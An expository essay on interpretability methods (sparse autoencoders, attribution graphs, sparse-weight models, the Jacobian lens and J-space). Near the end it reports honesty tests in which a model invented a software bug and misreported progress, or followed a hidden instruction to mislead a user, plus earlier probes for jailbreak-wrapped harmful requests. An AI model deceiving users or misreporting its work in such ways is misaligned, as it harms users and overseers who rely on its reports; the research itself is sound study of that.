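A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers train it on the activations of the network they want to understand, often the residual stream at one layer. An encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector:

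*z* = σ(*x* · *W*_enc + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *z* · *W*_dec + *b*_dec

The list *z* is much longer than *x*, with one number for each feature. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, σ sets a feature's strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Each row of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector *x̂* is a weighted sum of directions plus the constant *b*_dec. Training minimises:

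loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second counts the features with nonzero strength, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild the vector from a large and meaningless mixture of features.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the plane and reads them with dot products as above, and the loss includes a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active feature. The autoencoder rebuilds (−1, 1.73) exactly from one feature, for a loss of 0.1. When the first two features are both active at a strength of 1, it rebuilds the vector at half its length. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty for two features adds 0.2, for a total of 0.45. A dictionary with a separate entry for the pair could rebuild the vector exactly from one feature, for a loss of 0.1. If two properties often occur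 together, training may therefore produce one feature for the combination instead of one for each property.

The main autoencoders in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They have about 131,000 features, of which only around ten are active at a typical token, so someone inspecting a token can look at around ten feature strengths instead of thousands of neurons. But these features aren't a definitive list of what the model represents. Paulo and Belrose, whom Jørgensen and Hansen cite, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

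### Naming and testing features

Training produces directions without names, so researchers usually give another language model passages in which a feature is strongly active and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. These descriptions can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that ranked a random Italian example above a random non-Italian one 98.9% of the time, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

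A label can also fit the examples used to write it but not others. One feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences, where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the feature was active on the English words but not the French ones.

Intervention offers a stronger test. Researchers set the feature's strength to a chosen value, α, while the model is running. The autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly, so they save the error beforehand and add it back afterwards. The net effect is to move the original vector along one direction:

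*x*_new = *x* + (α − *z*_f) · *d*_f

Here *z*_f is the feature's original strength and *d*_f is its direction in the decoder. If raising a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes what the direction does in the model. Jørgensen and Hansen favour this test because a label based only on when a feature is active may reflect peculiarities of the texts used.

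### Tracing a two-hop question

The features of one layer show what is in the residual stream but not how the network computed it. A transcoder addresses this by approximating a feed-forward block. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding the input. Researchers can then replace the block's many neurons with a few active features that produce roughly the same output.

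In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combined transcoders with attribution graphs, in two papers called *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another as the model processes one prompt. In their version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to all the later ones. They hold fixed where each attention head looks, which makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

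contribution = strength of the source × (direction it writes · direction the target reads)

If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's direction, it adds 1.5 to the target's input. When information passes through attention heads, the calculation includes their weights. The graph also has entries for whatever the transcoders failed to predict.

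One of their examples is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". This is a two-hop question, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour the names of capitals. Both groups then strengthen features that favour "Austin". The graph also has a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

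The researchers tested the middle step by replacing the activity of the Texas features with that of California features. The model then answered "Sacramento". It had evidently used the intermediate fact, although the word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The method doesn't usually work this well. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are mostly successes. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) raises a broader concern that circuits built on learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstractions. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence against this for one step of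 one graph, but most links in most graphs haven't been tested this way.

### Are the features useful?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with a learned dictionary, so several groups have instead tested whether autoencoders help with a task that researchers can score without judging interpretability. If the features correspond to the concepts that a model uses, they should be useful inputs to a probe, especially one trained on few examples.

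Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on those features alone. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the model's original activations.

They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help a researcher who already had the five methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of held-out examples and scored it on another. They picked autoencoder probes for 14 tasks, but the average final score fell slightly. Adding the probes also gave no average gain with as few as two training examples, with very unequal numbers of the two answers, or with some of the labels flipped at random. When the test inputs differed in kind from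 the training inputs, as with the French living rooms, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

In an earlier study, Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Anthropic used the maximum strength of each feature across the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the maximum, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share dropped to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing autoencoder probes with weak ordinary ones.

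Autoencoders did help find mistakes in data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature was active on clearly ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the 1,000 labels they checked. An ordinary probe could also find bad labels, though the single feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

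Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had produced Gemma Scope, reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests wrapped in text meant to get around its safeguards. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for testing, and the test examples came from different sources and used tricks that the probes hadn't seen. A linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect on the new examples. A probe on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two.

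They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It did significantly worse on the new examples than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information needed. This is a more basic problem than a bad label, because relabeling features can't recover information missing from the dictionary.

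After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the group gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it still saw some use for them. The group had used them to discover, for example, that the harmful and harmless prompts in its data differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. It remained interested in using features to investigate unexplained behaviour, where researchers don't know in advance what to look for and so can't train a probe.

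*AxBench* tests detection and control together. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features and generated examples with and without each concept. In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three ratings gave the overall score. An answer that got zero on any of them therefore scored zero. The average results were:

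| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model with the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
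| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The features did badly on both tests, even though the concepts came from their own labels. Choosing a feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor labels were a large part of the problem in detection. The high score for word counts suggests the detection test was easy. But better detection didn't improve steering, and the linear probe was excellent at detection but steered even worse than the features. A direction that is good for detecting a property may be poor for changing it, as with the discs in Brodjian and colleagues' small world.

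Jørgensen and Hansen offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each forum, they matched features with tags, removed features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, although prompting still did better.

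The LoRA and feature scores aren't strictly comparable, because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts and the feature scores from the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the tags were simpler. Keeping only the 50 best matches shows how well the best features perform, and typical features may do much worse. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, which is a more informative result. Features that matched a tag well generally also pushed the model towards that topic, so their labels gave some information about cause as well as correlation.

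Better autoencoders may not fix the remaining problems by themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released over about two years and found a slight improvement in probing that wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, suggests that an autoencoder's error in rebuilding activations, which is a large part of what training minimises, may be a poor guide to its usefulness on other tasks.

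### Splitting the weights

Splitting the activations does not identify which weights produced them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights directly into pieces that are each meant to carry out one part of the computation. The pieces sum to the network's weight matrices, and the network should need only a few of them to process a given input.

A small matrix shows the idea. The matrix on the left is the sum of the two on the right:

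| Whole matrix | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

Given the input (1, 1), the whole matrix produces (3, 3). The first piece produces (3, 3) and the second produces (0, 0), so a researcher could delete the second without changing the result. For the input (1, −1), the second piece produces the entire output and the first produces (0, 0). Every entry in the whole matrix contributes to both pieces, so inspecting the entries one by one wouldn't reveal the pieces.

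Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for such pieces by minimising several quantities at once. One is the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. Another is the change in the network's output when it runs with only the few pieces that seem most responsible for that output. A third is the complexity of the pieces, which depends roughly on how many independent directions each piece reads and writes. ROME's edits were as simple as possible in this sense.

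Finding the responsible pieces relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change in each piece would affect the output but can be misleading about large changes. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey later that year, addresses this by testing the effect of removing pieces during training. It splits each matrix into pieces of the simplest kind and trains small networks to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. It then shrinks the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. Counting every piece as important would minimise this penalty, so the method also adds a penalty for each piece it counts as important.

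The two original papers tested these methods only on toy networks, mostly ones whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so that they could check the answers. The methods would have to scale much further to work on a language model with billions of weights. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still described an interpretable way to divide up the weights of ordinary models as something the field had yet to find.

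### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI train networks to be less tangled from the start, instead of splitting a tangled network after training. Their models resemble GPT-2 but learn from Python code. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 is left. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

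To see whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall ability. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

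One circuit decides whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which are neurons and other individual channels, and 9 connections, each of them one weight. It works as follows:

1. An early feed-forward block turns the opening mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
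2. An attention head uses the first signal as a key, which lets the last position find the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the second signal as a value, so it copies the type of mark to the last position, where the model predicts the matching one.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. This suggested that long lists would fool the model, because extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is much better evidence of understanding than fitting known behaviour.

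When the total number of weights in a sparse model is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that models of this kind will ever match the best ordinary ones. Even the three circuits they studied in detail, chosen because they looked simple, each took a researcher about a day.

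Researchers have also begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with small translators between the two models' activations at every layer. If a computation can switch from one model to the other partway through and still give the same output, the sparse model may serve as an interpretable substitute for the ordinary one. The results are still preliminary.

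*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applies this approach to single weights. It examines one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and the ordinary model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. So even a sparse model's weight file may be partly explicit to a person, unlike GPT-2 small's.

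### Is there an explanation to extract?

All these methods assume that a network contains structure that people can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends this assumption, arguing that a network's internal mechanisms are implicit explanations of its behaviour, which interpretability researchers extract. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities allow shorter descriptions. For example, an equation and a starting point can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A network that generalises should therefore contain structure that an explanation can expose.

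Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's own activations, layer by layer. This standard is strict because an explanation can predict the output correctly and still fail it. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another computes 100 × 101 / 2. Both output 5,050, so someone who thinks the second program keeps a running total would predict its output but be wrong about how it works. Similarly, the graph for the Dallas question is faithful only if its Texas step matches the network's activations.

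They acknowledge that every method of finding explanations relies on assumptions. Using a sparse autoencoder, for example, means assuming that features are linear and rarely active. They also acknowledge that a model may use alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which people can't understand even with help. Interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument for it and leave others to prove or refute it.

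Their argument has a gap even if every concept is intelligible. A network can exploit a regularity in the data without representing it in one place. It might learn the same rule many times, in separate pieces that each cover some of the cases. The network would still have a real mechanism, but a faithful description of it could be almost as long as the list of weights.

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2025 that ordinary training tends to produce networks like this, with what they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one concept also disturbs others that should be independent. Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they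 liked and a program varied the networks that drew them. The researchers used ordinary training to get other networks to draw the same pictures.

The two networks produced practically identical images but had different internal structures. In the Picbreeder network for the skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the rest of the face stayed sensible. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a face. The experiment shows that a network can behave perfectly without having an orderly structure. It doesn't show how far the problem extends to language models, which learn from an enormous variety of text rather than one picture.

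The two positions are compatible in principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on what they call "bags of faulty heuristics". They disagree with Kumar and colleagues mainly about how much of a typical network works this way. The larger circuits in OpenAI's ordinary models fit the pessimistic view, but they also fit superposition, where the structure is orderly and neurons are the wrong units for describing it.

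Poor results from an autoencoder are just as hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether their features missed harmful intent because the model has no single concept of it or because the autoencoder failed to learn one that exists. Both explanations are also possible for the English-only feature for living rooms. If a probe trained on English sentences also works on French ones, the model has a direction common to both languages, and the autoencoder caused the split. If no such probe can be found, the model itself may hold the concept in separate pieces. In tests with changed inputs, Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes often performed better than probes built from features, which indicates that the autoencoders are at least partly at fault.

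## Which internal representations the rest of the model can use

A sparse autoencoder can list properties that a network represents at one layer, but it doesn't show whether many parts of the network can use a given property or only a single later step does. Karmiloff-Smith's idea of explicit knowledge depends on this difference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for widely usable representations in Anthropic's Claude models. It identified directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say particular words, then tested whether the model also reasons with them. A small part of the activations played a role in both what the model says and how it reasons, and much of the model's other work continued without that part.

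### Reading words from the middle layers

The simplest way to read words from a middle layer is to apply the model's final scoring step to that layer's output, as Lv and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Researchers call the scores logits and the method the logit lens. It works well in late layers, but it assumes that every layer uses the same direction for the same word. This assumption often fails in earlier layers, and the method then produces words that make little sense.

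The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output from the stream at that layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer. For example, if "spider" in a middle layer often leads to "eight" in the output, the map may learn to turn "spider" into "eight", which hides the intermediate step.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, instead measures how the final stream responds to a slight change in the stream at an earlier layer, ℓ:

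*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number of the earlier stream. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in training. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own final steps:

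readout = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

*W*_U holds one scoring vector for each token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Leaving out *J*_ℓ gives the logit lens.

In the earlier toy network, "France" had the scoring vector (1, −1) and "Paris" had (1, 1). Suppose a middle layer stores the stream's second number with its sign reversed. If a researcher raises that number by 0.1, the second number in the final stream falls by 0.15 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, an average of 1 for each unit of increase. The first number passes through unchanged, so the average Jacobian keeps the first number and reverses the sign of the second. If the stream at this layer is (3, −1), the logit lens gives "France" a score of 4 and "Paris" a score of 2. The Jacobian lens first applies the average Jacobian, which changes the stream to (3, 1), so "France" scores 2 and "Paris" scores 4.

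Averaging a direction's effects over many prompts separates its general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. In a question about legs, strengthening the "spider" direction might raise the score of "eight". This happens in few other prompts, so it largely disappears from the average, while the direction's tendency to make the model output "spider" remains.

The average includes later positions because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before any question about sport appears. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word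 but quite likely to appear later. He attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens in the paper's quantitative tests to counting effects on later words.

### The J-space and the coordinate swap

The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of lens vectors could reconstruct almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that are sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive coefficients.

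An algorithm finds the J-space part of an activation by searching for the few lens vectors that best reconstruct it. The part they don't reconstruct is called the remainder. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations from a few directions, but someone has to name its features afterwards, while each lens vector already has a word attached. The lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

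In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, they often included words for things that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, while the model counted to five, the readouts included "halfway" and "done". In the last few layers, they mostly matched the next word of the output.

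To test whether a word in the readout matters, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. For a source word *s* and a target word *t*, they place the two lens vectors side by side in a grid, *V* = [*v*_s *v*_t], and compute:

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h*_new = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

The first line computes how strongly the activation *h* contains each vector, using the pseudoinverse *V*⁺ to account for any overlap between the vectors. The second line swaps the two strengths, an operation written as σ. Suppose "spider" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0, 1, 0), and *h* is (4, 1, 7). The strengths are 4 and 1, so the swap produces (1, 4, 7). The third number doesn't change because both vectors have 0 in that position.

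### Reports and reasoning

In the simplest test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

A second test involved words the model wasn't about to say. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the lens vector for "lightning" while the model was processing the question. The model named lightning as the thought, without having mentioned it earlier in its reply. It named the added concept in most trials of this kind.

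The model can also put concepts into the J-space when told to. When it had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" at later layers. Concepts appeared most often when the model was told to think about them, less often when it was told to ignore them, and least often when it was given no instruction.

These results don't show that the J-space part of a concept's representation matters more than the rest, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the two. They built a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the stream after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and its remainder, scaled the two to cause equally large changes, and repeated the test with sports and other categories.

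They did something similar for two-hop questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. To represent such an intermediate, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. The results were:

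| | Naming a chosen item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | About 10–15% |
| Successful swaps of the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Successful swaps of the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |
| What counts as success | New item among the five likeliest outputs | New answer is the likeliest output |

The naming result partly follows from the definition of lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues chose these vectors for their effect on output words, as they acknowledge, so removing them from a concept vector should reduce that vector's effect on output words. The two-hop result is more informative because the model never has to output the intermediate word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6", so some later part of the network must have used "ant" as an animal with a certain number of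 legs.

The 28% is evidence that the remainder contains usable information about the intermediate concept, but most of the remainder's effect disappears when researchers stop the J-space from changing. Later layers apparently convert some of this information into the J-space before the network uses it. By Kirsh's measure, the concept is less explicit in the remainder than in the J-space, because using it from the remainder takes an extra step.

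A lens vector for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by comparing the layers at which swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer began to work. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". In a simpler version of the test with 50 questions, swaps between raw lens vectors succeeded in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

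When a chain of reasoning has more steps, their results appear in order across the layers. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top of its readout in earlier layers, then 42, then 49 near the last layer. The J-space can also hold a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the readout contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" made the model end the line with "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

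### One representation for several tasks

A representation is widely available if different processes can use the same copy. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's internal representation of "France" for that of "China" on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the same swap changed the model's answer about currency to the yuan. If the model kept a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, one edit shouldn't have changed all the answers.

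The results of the larger test were more mixed. It covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each. Each category had four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs to swap, so there were 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. The swap made the expected answer the most likely output in 76 trials (40%), and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%).

Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. A swap was more likely to succeed if the original word's lens vector was strongly active beforehand. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use directions for them that don't match the lens vectors. The failures therefore don't show whether the model lacks a shared representation of each number or has one that the lens doesn't capture.

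This experiment also didn't test whether several processes could use a stored fact, such as "Paris", once the model had retrieved it. The prompts contained the word "France", so the swap changed which country the model looked up. The two-hop tests come closer because the model retrieves a fact and then uses it, but each trial involves only one use.

The weights provide some further evidence. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads also seemed to specialise in copying J-space content to later positions. When the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, the model reported an added thought 9% of the time, down from 54%. In ordinary text, disabling these heads changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the same number of random heads.

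Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, urge caution about this evidence in their part of the invited commentary. The lens selects directions that strongly influence later words, so these directions might be unusually influential even if they had little else in common and each worked through a separate mechanism. Butlin and his colleagues consider the specialised heads stronger but inconclusive evidence of shared machinery, because the scores are averages and a head might carry only fragments of the J-space.

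### Counting characters with and without the J-space

Some text has a line break whenever the next word would make a line too long. To continue it in the same format, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. This is hard because the model receives tokens of different lengths and no character count. Language models still do it well, and earlier research found line lengths represented in their activations.

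Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same kind of passage with three different tasks. In one, the model only had to continue the text. In another it had to state the length of a line, and in the third it had to give the first letter of that number. They then repeated each task with a swap that replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

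| Task | Numbers in the readout | Answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right width | No change |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The same pattern held across eleven passages. The model used the line length in the continuation task, but the length didn't appear in the J-space. It appeared when the model had to report it, and even more often when the model had to convert it into a word and find the first letter. The output of that last task contains no number, so the length can't have appeared only because the model was about to output it.

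The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a swap exchanges the strengths of two directions and changes little if no number is active. The stronger evidence is that the lens found no count, though it could have missed one in an unfamiliar form.

A similar experiment with languages avoids the problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the following question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap didn't affect.

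The researchers didn't alter the passage, so attention heads could still obtain "Spanish" from it, which may be how the model continued the text. The same information was available when the model had to name the language, but it answered according to the swapped word. The model therefore used different routes to the same fact in the two tasks. The experiment also shows that a word can be in the J-space without affecting the current task, just as a probe can read information that a network doesn't use.

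When the model brings the line length into the J-space, knowledge built into one skill becomes available to others, much as in Karmiloff-Smith's redescription. But redescription is a lasting change in a child, whereas the model's weights stay the same and the line length appears in the J-space only when a prompt requires it. The model presumably learned to make this conversion during training.

### Removing the J-space

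Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of the J-space at once. At every position in a band of middle layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and set the residual stream's component along each to zero. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so that any damage would come from losing intermediate content rather than the answer.

When the intervention covered the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. It also became much worse at summarisation, translation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, and performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. But it could still classify reviews as positive or not, find an answer in a passage, recognise ungrammatical sentences and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Most of its predictions on ordinary text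 changed little.

Written reasoning offered some protection. The model did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's models, a written result can replace one held internally.

Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic and the damaged ones flexible, but the division isn't always clear. They count recalling a single fact as automatic, yet removing the J-space severely damaged performance on TriviaQA, a quiz in which the model must produce the answer itself. Multiple-choice questions also test facts but supply the possible answers, so the damage may depend partly on whether the model has to produce new content. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

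### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with representations of words it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation might change how it behaves there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training on Haiku 4.5:

1. They collected 10,000 tasks, let the model begin each one, and stopped it at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
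3. They had the model write a reflection based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles from the text and trained the model to write the reflection without them.

The training never rewarded or corrected the model's behaviour in the tasks themselves, and the later tests didn't ask it to reflect. One test put the model in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, then asked for a progress report. The other gave it a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive):

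| Model | Invented bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, with ethics-related lens vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, with ethics-related lens vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more active in the J-space before the model began its answer. In the first test, removing the lens vectors for these and similar words undid most of the improvement but didn't affect the original model. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on those vectors. In the second test, removing them made both the original and the trained model more deceptive, so part of the effect of removing them was unrelated to the training.

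Nanda likes the technique but doesn't think it supports the paper's main claims much, since several other theories of how language models work could have suggested it. This objection seems right for the improvement in behaviour, because there are many ways that training a model to write about honesty could make it more honest. The removal experiment provides more specific evidence, at least in the first test.

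### Another model and a different vocabulary

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to repeat the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. They computed the lens from only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. Swaps weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction, and the model had moderate success at bringing concepts into the J-space on request. Tests with several languages and with typos also worked.

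The reasoning results were less encouraging. In two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The directions for related words such as "France" and "Paris" may overlap, so that changing one also changes the other. If so, the test doesn't reveal a separate intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. He still regards the core claim, that models keep intermediate results in a shared internal space, as confirmed. The evidence from Qwen alone seems too mixed to confirm this, at least for multi-step reasoning.

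Others can check this, because Anthropic has released code for the method and helped set up an online demo with open models. The lens also takes fairly little compute to produce. Nanda's group computed one for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour, using four prompts and eight graphics processors. The result seemed reasonable in tests, though the group hadn't checked those tests closely.

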